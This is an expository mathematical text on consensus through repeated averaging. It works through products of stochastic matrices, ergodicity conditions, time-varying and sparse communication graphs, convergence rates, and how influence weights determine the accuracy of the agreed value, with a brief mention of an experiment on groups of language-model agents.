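Suppose odd rounds use A and even rounds use B. A Markov chain with these matrices jumps to state 1 with probability 0.8 in odd rounds and 0.2 in even rounds, whatever its current state. The starting state has no effect after one jump, but the probabilities alternate forever between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). If two learners average with the same matrices, both hold 0.8 x_1(0) + 0.2 x_2(0) after round 1 and keep that value, because averaging equal values leaves them unchanged.

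Multiplying the product on the left by a new matrix replaces each row with a weighted average of the existing rows, so each entry stays between the smallest and largest entries in its column. Multiplying on the right mixes the columns instead, and entries can move outside that range.

Mott and Schneider (1957), in *Matrix Norms applied to Weakly Ergodic Markov Chains*, call a Markov chain *weakly ergodic* if its probabilities become independent of the starting state, and *strongly ergodic* if they also tend to a limit. The chain that alternates between A and B is weakly but not strongly ergodic. For averaging, the two properties are equivalent, a result that Touri and Nedić (2011), in *On Backward Product of Stochastic Matrices*, cite from Chatterjee and Seneta (1977). If all the matrices are doubly stochastic, the columns of every product sum to 1, so rows that become identical must approach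 (1/N, …, 1/N), whatever the order of multiplication.

Touri and Nedić's definition of ergodicity for changing weights requires the rows of the product to merge whichever round the product starts from. If W(1) has identical rows and every later matrix leaves all values unchanged, the learners agree after one round. But if something, such as new training data, pushed them apart after round 1, they would never agree again.

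### Positive weights that fade too fast

In every round of the running example, the smallest overlap is 0.5. If the weights change, the overlap can be positive in every round and still approach zero. Two learners with a fading mutual weight show what happens then. In round t, let each learner give the other the weight

e_t = 1/(2(t+1)²)

and keep the rest for itself. The weights are 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, as if each learner became more sure of its own view in every round. All the matrices are positive and doubly stochastic, and repeating any one of them forever would bring the two learners to agreement. Even the weights of round 100 would cut the gap a thousandfold if the learners kept them for about 70,000 rounds.

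Each round multiplies the gap between the two learners by 1 − 2e_t, which is

1 − 1/(t+1)² = t(t+2)/(t+1)².

Most factors cancel when we multiply these together. The product for the first T rounds is

(1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × … × T(T+2)/(T+1)² = (T+2)/(2(T+1)),

which falls from 0.75 after one round towards 1/2, and never goes below it. Learners that start at 0 and 1 keep their mean of 0.5, so they end at 0.25 and 0.75. The product of the matrices does converge, but its rows converge to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

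This failure is hard to recognise because, by round 100, each learner moves by only about 0.000025 per round. Both converge, but to different values. The weights in this example are row-stochastic and positive in every round, which is all that Fan and colleagues require of the weights in their theorem on prediction consensus, discussed in a later section.

Learners can still reach agreement when the weights fade. If the mutual weight is 1/(2(t+1)) instead, round t multiplies the gap by t/(t+1), so the gap is 1/(t+1) after t rounds and goes to zero. The table below compares both cases with a constant weight, for two learners that start at 0 and 1.

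| Mutual weight in round t | Sum of 1 − τ over all rounds | Gap after 10 rounds | Gap after 100 rounds | Limit of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | infinite | 0.107 | 2 × 10^−10 | 0 |
| 1/(2(t+1)) | infinite | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 1/(2(t+1)²) | 0.645 | 0.545 | 0.505 | 0.5 |

### How much weight is enough

The second column of the table contains the general condition. Learners reach consensus if the sum of 1 − τ(W(t)) over all rounds is infinite. Setting a = 1 − τ(W(t)) in the inequality 1 − a ≤ e^(−a), where e is now the base of the natural logarithm, shows that the product of the coefficients up to round t is at most exp(−[(1 − τ(W(1))) + … + (1 − τ(W(t)))]). If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the product goes to zero.

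In practice, the easiest way to guarantee an infinite sum is to keep every entry of every W(t) at or above a fixed ε > 0. Any two rows then overlap by at least Nε, so τ(W(t)) ≤ 1 − Nε in every round. With ten learners and ε = 0.01, the spread falls by at least 10% per round, and a thousandfold reduction takes at most 66 rounds, however the weights vary above ε.

A much weaker condition is also enough: in each round, everybody, including the learner itself, gives some learner a weight of at least 0.05. That learner can differ from round to round, and all the other weights can be zero or change arbitrarily. Any two rows then overlap by at least 0.05. Since the previous section's bound of δ per round did not depend on the weights being fixed, a thousandfold reduction takes at most 135 rounds. A designer can also impose a lower bound by mixing a little uniform averaging into every W(t), as PageRank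 does.

An infinite sum is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. The ring has τ = 1 in every round, so its sum is zero, but its learners still agree. The rows merge from every starting round if and only if one can divide the rounds into blocks of consecutive rounds so that the sum of 1 − τ over the products of the blocks is infinite. If such blocks exist, the argument above applies to them. Conversely, if the rows merge from every starting round, one can end each block once τ of its product falls below 1/2, so each block adds at least 1/2 to the sum.

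A different condition is necessary for agreement in every group, whatever its graph. For every division of the learners into two subgroups, the total weight that members of each subgroup give to members of the other, summed over all rounds, must be infinite. Touri and Nedić call this the *infinite flow property*. Suppose the total for some division is finite. From some round on, the remaining weight between the two subgroups is then less than 1. If one subgroup starts that round at 0 and the other at 1, the highest value in the lower subgroup can rise in each round by at most the weight that one of its members gives to the upper subgroup. The lowest value in the upper subgroup can likewise fall by at most the weight that one of its members gives to the lower subgroup. These movements add up to less than 1, so a gap remains. For the two learners above, the total is 0.645, so this argument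 guarantees a gap of at least 0.355. The actual gap is 0.5.

Infinite flow does not guarantee agreement. Two learners who swap values forever exchange a weight of 2 in every round, but they never agree if they start with different values. Touri and Nedić therefore introduce a stricter condition, which also requires infinite flow between groups whose members change from round to round, as long as the group sizes stay the same. The swap fails this condition, because a group that consists of learner 1 in odd rounds and learner 2 in even rounds never exchanges any weight with the other group. They prove that the condition is necessary for agreement for all row-stochastic matrices, and also sufficient if the matrices are doubly stochastic.

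*On the Convergence of Doubly Stochastic Markov Chains* (Bouthat, Doyon and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for doubly stochastic matrices that is easier to compute. It builds on a 1980 result by Schwarz, which guarantees convergence to uniform weights if the smallest entries of the matrices have an infinite sum. Schwarz's test correctly gives no guarantee for the two learners, whose smallest entries e_t sum to only about 0.32. But any matrix that contains a zero adds nothing to the sum. Bouthat and colleagues replace the smallest entry with 1 minus the matrix's second-largest singular value, which for symmetric weights is 1 minus the second-largest absolute value of the eigenvalues. On the ring of ten learners, every round then adds 0.127, so the sum is infinite and the new test proves agreement where both the smallest entry and τ failed.

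### Hajnal, Wolfowitz, and Chatterjee and Seneta

These results come from the theory of Markov chains and were only later applied to networks of machines. In the 1950s, the statistician John Hajnal studied chains with changing probabilities and defined weak and strong ergodicity for them. He also introduced scrambling matrices. Mott and Schneider built on his work and gave an example of a chain that alternates between two kinds of matrix. Without a small adjustment to one row, the chain would split into two pairs of states that never mix. If the adjustments α_1, α_2, … have an infinite sum, the chain is weakly ergodic.

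Hajnal (1958) showed that a product of stochastic matrices can fail to converge even if the powers of each factor converge. *Products of indecomposable, aperiodic, stochastic matrices* (Wolfowitz, 1963) gives a condition that rules this out. Let A_1, …, A_k be stochastic matrices of the same size, and suppose that every product of them, of any length and in any order, with repetitions allowed, is SIA. Then for every ε > 0 there is a number ν such that the rows of any product of at least ν factors differ by at most ε. If each new matrix is multiplied on the left, as in repeated averaging, the product therefore converges to a matrix with identical rows.

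The I in SIA stands for *indecomposable*, not *irreducible*, which is a stronger condition. A matrix is indecomposable if its graph has a single minimal closed group. The matrix [[1, 0], [0.5, 0.5]] from the previous section, for example, is SIA but not irreducible. Positive matrices are both indecomposable and irreducible, so the distinction doesn't matter for them.

The proof by Anthonisse and Tijms shows why the set has to be finite. They use a lemma from Wolfowitz's paper: under the assumption on products, there is a length v such that every product of v factors is scrambling, meaning that any two of its rows overlap. A finite set has only finitely many products of this length, so the smallest overlap among them, γ, is greater than zero. Every block of v rounds therefore has a coefficient of at most 1 − γ. After n rounds, the entries in each column differ by at most (1 − γ)^[n/v], where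 [n/v] is the number of complete blocks. Convergence is exponential, at a rate that does not depend on the order of the matrices.

The two learners with fading weights satisfy all the other assumptions, because their matrices and the products of those matrices are positive, and positive stochastic matrices are SIA. But they use infinitely many different matrices, and for any block length the overlap goes to zero in later blocks, so no single γ > 0 works for all blocks. An infinite set is not a problem in itself. Ofir and Morse (2026), in *On Determining the Convergence Rate of an Infinite Product of Stochastic Matrices*, discuss the theory for infinite sets that are *compact*, which for stochastic matrices means that the set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The matrices with fading weights approach the identity matrix, under which each learner ignores the other,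 so any compact set containing them must also contain the identity, which is not SIA.

For a finite set of positive matrices, the argument with τ finishes the proof in one step, without Wolfowitz's theorem, because the smallest weight in the set is a common lower bound. The theorem is useful when some weights are zero. Its condition on all products is then essential and can be hard to check.

Chatterjee and Seneta applied this theory to repeated averaging in 1977, three years after DeGroot's paper on fixed weights. They let members of a panel change their weights between rounds and showed that weak and strong ergodicity coincide for averaging. So if the differences between members disappear, the members also converge to a shared value. *Theorems about Ergodicity and Class-Ergodicity of Chains* summarizes the sufficient conditions in several later papers as interaction rates that do not vanish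 and a communication graph that is repeatedly connected. The fading weights violate the first condition, although their graph is complete in every round.

How fast a product converges is harder to determine than whether it converges. If all the matrices come from a compact set of scrambling matrices, the largest τ in the set bounds the convergence factor in every round. Ofir and Morse note that little is known about the rate for other sets. They propose a replacement for the second-largest eigenvalue, defined as the limit, as t grows, of the t-th root of the largest τ among all products of t matrices from the set. For a compact set, every infinite product converges to identical rows exactly when this limit is below 1. The limit is 0.97 for the alternating matrices W_odd and W_even, although the second-largest eigenvalue modulus of each matrix is 0.

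## Sparse and changing graphs: when good rounds combine badly

In most real groups, each learner hears from only a few others each round, because some links do not exist and others are temporarily down. The matrix for that round then contains zeros. Often some pair of learners has no source in common, so the contraction coefficient is 1 and that round alone may not reduce the group's disagreement. If one such matrix repeats forever, the graph test for fixed weights still determines whether the learners agree. But if the matrices change, the group can disagree forever even when every matrix passes that test.

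### Two matrices that undo each other

Suppose three learners use the matrices

A = [[0, 1, 0], [0, 1/2, 1/2], [1, 0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0, 1], [1, 0, 0], [0, 1/2, 1/2]].

Under A, learner 1 copies learner 2, learner 3 copies learner 1, and learner 2 averages its own value with learner 3's. Under B, learner 1 copies learner 3, learner 2 copies learner 1, and learner 3 averages its own value with learner 2's. Both matrices are irreducible, and both are aperiodic because one learner in each gives itself weight. A group that used only A or only B would reach agreement fairly fast. The second-largest eigenvalue modulus is 0.71 in both cases, so reducing disagreement a thousandfold takes about 20 rounds.

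Now let the group alternate, with B in odd rounds and A in even rounds. Two rounds together multiply the values by

AB = [[1, 0, 0], [1/2, 1/4, 1/4], [0, 0, 1]].

Learners 1 and 3 return to their starting values every two rounds. Learner 2 settles at two thirds of learner 1's starting value plus one third of learner 3's.

| | Start | Round 1 (B) | Round 2 (A) | Round 3 (B) | Round 4 (A) | Later odd rounds | Later even rounds |
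|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Learner 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.9 | 0.769 | 0.9 | tends to 0.8 |
| Learner 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.638 | 0.6 | tends to 0.7 | 0.6 |

The two values survive because other learners store them without averaging them. In an odd round, learner 2 copies learner 1's value and learner 1 copies learner 3's. In the next round, learner 1 copies its old value back from learner 2, while learner 3 copies its old value back from learner 1.

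Only strict alternation has this effect. Any two rows of A² overlap by at least 1/4, as do any two rows of B², so the spread falls by at least a quarter whenever the same matrix is used twice in a row. If a coin toss picked the matrix in each round, the learners would agree with probability one.

Doubly stochastic weights do not prevent the failure. Blondel and Olshevsky give two such matrices for five learners. Repeating either one would bring the whole group to the mean of its starting values. Under the first, learner 1 copies learner 2 and learner 5 copies learner 1. Under the second, learner 1 copies learner 5 and learner 2 copies learner 1. If the group alternates between them, starting with the second, learners 1 and 5 return to their starting values every two rounds. The other three converge to the mean of their own starting values, so the group ends with three different values.

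### The standard cure

Both examples depend on learners that put no weight on their own values. If each learner in the three-learner example keeps a weight of 0.1 on itself and scales its other weights by 0.9, the alternating group does agree, and the disagreement falls a thousandfold in about 50 rounds.

The usual theorem requires every learner to give itself a weight of at least some fixed α > 0 in every round, and every other weight to be either zero or at least α. It also requires a number L such that combining the arrows from any L consecutive rounds gives an irreducible graph. No single round needs a connected graph. In *Convergence in Multiagent Coordination, Consensus, and Flocking* (2005), Blondel, Hendrickx and colleagues credit the algorithm and its original analysis to John Tsitsiklis and co-authors, who worked on distributed computation. *Constrained Consensus* (2008) uses the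 same rules for the weights and also requires them to be doubly stochastic.

Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved a version for agents that move in a plane at equal speed. Each agent sets its heading to the mean of its own heading and those of all agents within a fixed radius, so the graph changes as they move. They call a collection of graphs *jointly connected* if the graph containing all their links is connected. If the rounds divide into consecutive windows of bounded length and the graphs in each window are jointly connected, all headings converge to a common one. Only finitely many graphs are possible, so they applied Wolfowitz's theorem to the products over the windows.

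A direct proof needs only the contraction coefficient. Suppose learner i gives weight to learner j in some round of a window. Before that round, learner j gives its own value a weight of at least α in each round. Learner i then gives learner j's value a weight of at least α, and gives its own value at least α in each later round. By the end of the window, learner j's starting value therefore has a weight of at least α^L in learner i's value. The graph of the window's product thus contains every arrow that appears during the window, and every self-loop.

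Some learners' current values contain a share of a given learner's starting value. No learner ever leaves this set, because each gives some weight to its own value. Because the combined graph is irreducible, at least one outsider listens to a member during each window and joins the set, until the set includes everyone. This takes at most N − 1 windows. The same holds for every starting value, so the product over N − 1 windows is positive and its entries are at least α^(L(N−1)). Each block of N − 1 windows therefore multiplies the spread by at most 1 − Nα^(L(N−1)), so the spread goes to zero.

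Suppose learners 1 and 2 average their values equally in odd rounds, and learners 2 and 3 do so in even rounds. Neither round's graph is connected, but together the two graphs link all three learners. The matrix product over one two-round window has rows (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), so it still contains a zero. After two windows, the smallest entry is 1/4, above the guaranteed minimum of 1/16.

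### Long waits and old messages

The condition on windows is necessary in general, even if every link keeps coming back. Blondel and colleagues describe a counterexample from an earlier textbook. In one numerical version, three learners start at 0, 0 and 1. In each round, one learner replaces its value with the average of its own and one other's, and the rest keep theirs. Learner 1 averages with learner 3 for three rounds, then learner 3 with learner 2 for four, then learner 2 with learner 1 for five. The cycle then repeats, with each turn still lasting one round longer than the one before.

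Each round halves the distance to the source, so a long turn almost copies the source's value. If the copies were exact, the values 0 and 1 would circulate in the group forever. The copying errors are at most 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on, which add up to at most 1/4, so the largest value never falls below 3/4 and the smallest never rises above 1/4. All the positive weights are 1/2 or 1, so the learners fail to agree only because the waits keep growing.

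Learners can still agree when the waits between communications grow, if they grow slowly enough. Suppose every positive weight is at least α = 1/2, and divide the rounds into blocks that are each long enough for their product to be positive. If block n lasts log₂ n rounds, the entries of its product are at least 1/n, and the learners agree because the sum of 1/n over all blocks is infinite. *Convergence of products of stochastic matrices with positive diagonals* (Lorenz, 2007) shows that block lengths can always grow like log(log n), while growth like log n requires large enough weights. *Convergence to consensus in multiagent systems and the lengths of inter-communication intervals* (2011) also allows windows to grow slowly with the logarithm of time.

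Blondel and colleagues report that if links always run both ways, the group agrees as long as the links that appear after any given round connect everyone, however rarely they appear. Jadbabaie and colleagues had left open whether their result needed windows without gaps between them. To see why gaps do no harm here, suppose the values are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The learner at 1 stays there until it exchanges values with another learner, and both then end the round with at least α. The pair can average with each other for any number of rounds without either falling below α. At the next contact with an outsider, all three end with at least α². After at most N − 1 such contacts, everyone holds at least α^(N−1), so the spread has shrunk by at least that amount. In the counterexample, by contrast, learner 1's own value fades while it listens to learner 3, and learner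 3 takes nothing from it.

Links need not be exactly two-way in every round. Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri (2022), in *Towards a Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Strongly Aperiodic Stochastic Chains*, use a looser condition called *approximate reciprocity*. For any division of the learners into two subgroups and any stretch of rounds, let F be the total weight that one subgroup gives the other, and G the total weight it gets in return. The condition requires that some constants p > 0 and β satisfy pF ≤ G + β for every division and every stretch. In the counterexample, during a turn of m rounds learner 1 gives learner 3 a total weight of m/2 and nobody gives learner 1 anything, so no β is large enough for all turns.

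Parasnis and colleagues assume a fixed positive lower bound on self-weights but not on the other weights. Under this assumption, they prove that every learner's influence weight stays above some fixed positive level, whichever round one starts counting from, if and only if the matrices are approximately reciprocal. For such matrices, the influence weights are unique exactly when pairs of learners whose weights on each other have an infinite sum connect the whole group. In that case the learners also agree. These two results extend the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which establishes that π is positive and unique for fixed weights. Agreement does not require approximate reciprocity, since a group with one stubborn learner violates it and still agrees.

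If those pairs leave the group in several disconnected parts, each part agrees internally. Without reciprocity, some learners may not settle at all. Suppose learners 1 and 3 hold fixed values of 0.9 and 0.6, and learner 2 averages equally with learner 1 in odd rounds and with learner 3 in even rounds. Learner 2 ends up alternating between 0.8 and 0.7 forever, whereas with fixed weights it would settle. Lorenz's theorem covers this case. Each closed group reaches a consensus, while the other learners may keep moving among the groups' values.

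Delayed messages cause a related problem. Blondel and colleagues give an example with two learners that start at 0 and 1 and average equally in every round, but throughout a phase of m rounds, each uses the value that the other held when the phase began. They meet at the midpoint after the first round, then keep moving towards each other's old value. By the end of a long phase they have nearly swapped values, and the gap after m rounds is 1 − 2 × 2^(−m) times what it was at the start of the phase. If the phases last 2 rounds, then 3, then 4 and so on, these factors are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so the gap at the end of a phase is never below 0.288. If the age of the messages has an upper limit, the theorem with windows still holds. So when models exchange predictions at different times, a learner must not rely on ever older predictions from the others.

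### When any matrix may come next

The theorem with windows puts a condition on the schedule, but sometimes nobody controls the schedule, and any matrix from some set may come up in any round. Blondel and Olshevsky call the set a *consensus set* if every sequence of its matrices leads to agreement from every starting point. A sequence may repeat one matrix forever, so every matrix in a consensus set must be SIA. A and B are both SIA, but {A, B} is not a consensus set.

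Their exact test traces values backwards. For any two learners, it lists the sources of each, meaning the learners that learner gave weight to in the latest round, then the sources of those sources in the round before, and so on. If the two lists share a member at the same step, the corresponding rows of the product overlap. If some choice of matrices prevents this at every step, the two learners can disagree forever. With A and B, learner 1's value comes from learner 2, and before that from learner 1, while learner 3's value comes from learner 1, and before that from learner 3. The lists share no member at any step, although learner 1 appears in both at different steps.

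There are only finitely many pairs of disjoint lists, so two lists that avoid each other forever must return to an earlier pair. The matrices between the two visits then form a cycle that can be repeated indefinitely. Blondel and Olshevsky prove that a compact set fails to be a consensus set exactly when there are two such cycles of nonempty lists that are disjoint at every step. They call this the *avoiding sets condition*. If no such cycles exist, any two lists must meet within a bounded number of rounds. Compactness then gives one lower bound on the overlap for all products of that length, and the contraction argument completes the proof.

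It is enough to check cycles of up to 3^N − 2^(N+1) + 1 steps, the number of ordered pairs of disjoint nonempty lists. The question is therefore decidable for a finite set of matrices, because a computer can check all the possibilities. The limit is 12 steps for three learners and 57,002 for ten, and it roughly triples with each additional learner.

No method can avoid this kind of growth in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Blondel and Olshevsky show that a fast test for whether just two matrices form a consensus set would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. They turn a formula into two graphs, and choosing one of them for a round corresponds to setting one variable to true or false. A satisfying assignment corresponds to a sequence of graphs in which one particular learner never hears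 from a stubborn one. The two matrices therefore form a consensus set exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. The result applies to arbitrary matrices, so a designer can avoid the problem by choosing matrices from a family with a simpler test.

Symmetric matrices, in which any two learners give each other equal weight, form such a family. A compact set of them is a consensus set exactly when the graph of every matrix in it is connected and not bipartite. (A graph is bipartite if the learners can be split into two groups and each learner listens only to the other group, so any self-weight in a connected graph rules it out.) With symmetric weights, a group never has fewer sources than members, and if the numbers are equal, the sources' own sources are exactly the original group. Two lists that never overlap must therefore keep their sizes, and repeating a single matrix from the cycle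 would also keep them apart. With doubly stochastic matrices, the sizes also never shrink, but the sources may listen to learners outside the original group, so different matrices can pass a value around, as in the five-learner example. If links run both ways but the weights differ, the test no longer applies, and deciding whether a set is a consensus set is NP-hard for three matrices.

For matrices that are not symmetric, one can check each matrix separately for a property that the mathematician Sarymsakov introduced. A matrix is a *Sarymsakov matrix* if, for any two nonempty groups of learners with no member in common, either the groups have a common source or together they have more sources than members. If we trace two learners' sources back round by round, the two sets must therefore grow in total at every step until they share a member. Because the number of learners is finite, they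 eventually do, so any compact set of these matrices is a consensus set. The class includes every matrix in which everyone has self-weight and some learner is reachable from all the others, and that learner can differ between matrices. Self-weight makes each member of a group one of its own sources. At least one of the two groups lacks the reachable learner, so it must have a source outside itself, which is either shared with the other group or brings the total number of sources above the number of members.

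A is not a Sarymsakov matrix, because learner 1's only source is learner 2 and learner 3's only source is learner 1, which makes two sources for two learners. In *Products of Generalized Stochastic Sarymsakov Matrices*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2015) take any SIA matrix outside the Sarymsakov class and construct another SIA matrix such that the product of the two is not SIA. For A, their construction gives a matrix that differs from B only in that learner 3 weights all three learners equally.

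### How fast sparse products converge

The proof with windows guarantees agreement, but its bound on the number of rounds is loose. In the example of two alternating pairs, it guarantees a thousandfold reduction in disagreement within 136 rounds, while 11 are enough from any starting values. With ten learners, α = 0.1 and windows of five rounds, the bound is about 3 × 10^46 rounds. For symmetric weights, a bound in *Consensus and Products of Random Stochastic Matrices* (Bajović, Xavier and colleagues, 2012) reduces this to about 7 × 10^12, which is still useless as a prediction.

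Even when τ = 1, some other measure of disagreement might shrink in every round. Jadbabaie and colleagues tried quadratic measures, which are weighted sums of squared disagreements. For connected graphs on ten agents, a numerical search showed that no single quadratic measure works for all the matrices. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *On the Nonexistence of Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Consensus Algorithms*, then proved by example that a quadratic measure that works for all the matrices need not exist.

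In July 2026, Ofir and Morse extended this to a much wider family of measures, the submultiplicative consensus seminorms, which includes the coefficient τ. Such a seminorm assigns each matrix a number that is zero exactly when the rows are identical, and the number for a product of matrices is at most the product of their numbers. With more than two learners, every such seminorm is at least 1 for some matrix with self-weights and a learner whom everyone can reach. The same is therefore true of the larger Sarymsakov class.

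The proof uses two matrices, X and Y. In X, learner 1 keeps its value, learner 2 averages with learner 1, and learner 3 averages with learner 2. X belongs to the class, but learners 1 and 3 have no common source. In Y, learner 2 copies learner 3 and the others keep their values. The product XY applies Y first, so learners 1 and 3 never change. Suppose some seminorm were below 1 for the whole class. Every stochastic matrix is a limit of positive matrices, which all belong to the class, so the seminorm of Y would be at most 1. The seminorm of XY would then be below 1, and repeating XY would bring the learners to agreement, which it does not.

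This rules out a single measure that works round by round for the whole class, but not exponential convergence. Ofir and Morse prove that for any compact set of matrices whose products all converge to identical rows, and for any of these seminorms, there is a number k such that every product of k matrices from the set has a seminorm below 1. The impossibility result does not apply to doubly stochastic matrices with self-weights and a connected graph, because their second-largest singular value is below 1 in every round.

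Bajović and colleagues calculate how likely a group is to remain far from agreement after many rounds when links fail at random. They assume symmetric matrices drawn independently each round from the same distribution, with self-weights and a lower bound on positive weights. In the long run, the probability of still being at least a given distance from agreement is multiplied by a factor p each round. Here p is the probability that a round's graph belongs to the most likely collection of graphs whose union is disconnected. If every possible graph is connected, the probability of remaining far from agreement falls faster than any exponential.

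On a ring of ten learners where each link works half the time, the group stays disconnected as long as at least two links have never worked. Two given links both fail in a round with probability 1/4, so p = 1/4. After ten rounds, the chance that the group is still disconnected is about 4 in 100,000. But p describes only these rare failures, and typical convergence can be much slower. Even with all links working, the ring needs 51 rounds to reduce disagreement a thousandfold under the Metropolis weights.

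For weights that are not symmetric, Bajovic, Xavier and Sinopoli (2012), in *Products of stochastic matrices*, find the same kind of rate. It depends on the most likely way for the combined graph to lack a directed tree, that is, to have no learner that everyone can reach. Independence between rounds matters in both results, because a link that fails once and stays down for weeks can delay agreement much longer than these probabilities suggest. *Exponential convergence of multiagent systems with lack of connection* (2025) gives sufficient conditions on communication failures under which systems still reach consensus whenever they would without failures. They converge more slowly, at rates the paper gives explicitly.

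## What the learners agree on: influence weights and how to set them

The conditions in the previous sections guarantee that the learners end up with the same value, but not that the value is good. If every learner copies one badly trained learner, the group agrees perfectly on bad predictions. The agreed value depends on the influence weights π, the common row of the rank-one limit.

With fixed weights, π follows from an argument that Golub and Jackson set out. The learners reach the same final value whether one starts counting before round 1 or after it. Applying π to the starting values must therefore give the same number as applying it to the values after round 1. This holds for all starting values only if π = πW. For learner 1 in the running example, the equation is

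π_1 = 0.6 π_1 + 0.2 π_2 + 0.1 π_3.

Learners 1 and 3 have mirror-image rows and learner 2 gives them equal weight, so π_1 = π_3 and the equation becomes 0.3 π_1 = 0.2 π_2. The influence weights sum to 1, so π = (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The agreed value is (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6)/7 = 0.557. It is below the plain average of 0.6 because learner 2 started with the lowest value and has the largest influence weight.

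A learner's influence depends on who gives it weight as well as how much it receives. The equation multiplies the weight from each learner by that learner's influence. Learner 2 receives 1.2 of the 3 units of weight in the matrix, or 40%, but its influence is 43% because half of that weight comes from learner 2 itself, the most influential of the three.

### Weights that keep the plain average

After one round, the sum of the learners' values equals the sum of their old values, each multiplied by its column's total in W. If W is doubly stochastic, every column sums to 1, so the plain average stays the same in every round. If the learners reach agreement, they must therefore agree on that average. Every influence weight is then 1/N, and *The robustness of democratic consensus* (2015) describes this as all agents contributing equally to the final belief. Conversely, equal influence weights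 satisfy π = πW only if every column of W sums to 1.

In the running example, the columns sum to 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9. Changing one row makes them all sum to 1. If learner 2 uses the weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) instead of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), it puts more weight on the others' values and loses its extra influence. The values after round 1 are then 0.69, 0.57 and 0.54. Their mean is still 0.6, and the group converges to 0.6.

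### Why the order of the rounds matters

If the weights change between rounds, π depends on the order of the matrices. When the first matrix has identical rows, as both A and B do in the earlier example, the learners agree after round 1 and later rounds change nothing. Two learners who start at 0.9 and 0.3 both end at 0.78 if A, with rows (0.8, 0.2), comes first, and at 0.42 if B, with rows (0.2, 0.8), comes first.

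Each round usually narrows the range of possible outcomes, but the past rounds alone don't determine π exactly. After two rounds of the running example, learner 1's final influence can still be anything from 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the weights from round 3 onwards. After eight rounds, it must lie between 0.284 and 0.288.

Belabbas and Chen (2020), in *Triangulated Laman Graphs, Local Stochastic Matrices, and Limits of Their Products*, note that the limit of a matrix product generally depends on the order of multiplication, even if all the matrices come from a finite set. They construct a family in which the limit depends only on the first matrix. In each round, three learners who form a triangle in the graph adopt one common weighted average of their values. Consecutive triangles must be the same or share two learners, and every triangle must recur infinitely often.

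An example with four learners and two triangles shows why this works. Suppose learners 1, 2 and 3 average with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and learners 4, 3 and 2 average with the same weights, in that order. Using a triangle twice in a row changes nothing, since its members already agree, so every schedule amounts to alternating between the triangles, and the only choice is which goes first. If the triangle of learners 1, 2 and 3 goes first, the influence weights are (5/15, 4/15, 1/15, 5/15), and learner 2 has four times the influence of learner 3. If the other triangle goes first, the weights are (5/15, 1/15, 4/15, 5/15), and learner 2 has a quarter of learner 3's influence.

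The order of the matrices doesn't affect the agreed value if they all share the same influence weights, because every round then preserves the same weighted average. Doubly stochastic matrices are one such family.

### How accurate is the agreed value?

Suppose each learner starts with the true value plus an independent error that has mean zero and variance s². The agreed value is a weighted average, so the errors enter it with weights π_i. Variances of independent errors add up, and multiplying an error by π_i multiplies its variance by π_i². The agreed value therefore has variance

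s² (π_1² + π_2² + … + π_N²).

The sum of the squared influence weights is smallest, at 1/N, when all the weights are equal. In the running example, it is 17/49 = 0.347, compared with 0.333 for the plain average, so the uneven weights do little harm.

Equal weights reduce accuracy much more in a star network. Suppose 99 learners each communicate only with a hundredth, the hub, and every learner gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours. The hub gives 1/100 to each of the 100 learners, including itself, and each outer learner gives 1/2 to itself and 1/2 to the hub. Golub and Jackson use the fact that influence is proportional to degree when weights are equal and links are two-way. A learner's degree is the number of learners it listens to, including itself, so the hub has degree 100 and the others have degree 2, for a total of 298. The hub's influence is 100/298, or about 0.34,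 and each other learner's is 0.0067. The variance of the agreed value is (100² + 99 × 2²)/298² = 0.117 s², against 0.01 s² for the plain average. The agreed value is only as accurate as the plain average of eight or nine learners, so most of the group's information is lost.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, apply the same formula to groups of language-model agents. They call the reciprocal of the sum of squared weights the effective sample size. For the star, it is 8.5. In their model, agents concentrate their attention on prominent sources. If their attention is narrow enough and one hub dominates, the effective sample size stays at 8 or below, however many agents join.

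In one of their experiments, 24 copies of a model each held a different clue to a puzzle, with one confidently wrong agent at the hub. Accuracy was 0.64 higher when agents attended to many sources than when they attended to few, and removing the wrong agent eliminated the collapse in accuracy. A rule that made heavily read agents count for less, pushing the weights towards a doubly stochastic matrix, raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.61 over the rounds of discussion. The researchers controlled which messages each agent saw, so the experiment tests the effect of narrow attention but not how narrow the models' own attention is. The hub was also wrong by design rather than noisy, a case the variance formula doesn't cover.

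The formula also holds only for independent errors, but learners often train on overlapping data. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance becomes s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)(π_1² + … + π_N²)]. With ρ = 0.5, the star's variance is 0.559 s² and the plain average's is 0.505 s². The choice of weights matters much less here because no weights can remove an error that all the learners share.

If some learners are more accurate than others, the plain average is no longer the best choice. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) prove in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* that, when learner i has variance σ_i², the agreed value has the smallest variance if each learner's influence is proportional to 1/σ_i². If learner 2 of the running example has variance s²/2 and the others have s², the best influence weights are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which give a variance of 0.250 s². The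 weights (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) give 0.255 s², and the plain average gives 0.278 s². If learner 2 instead has twice the variance of the others, the weights (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) give 0.531 s², worse than the plain average's 0.444 s².

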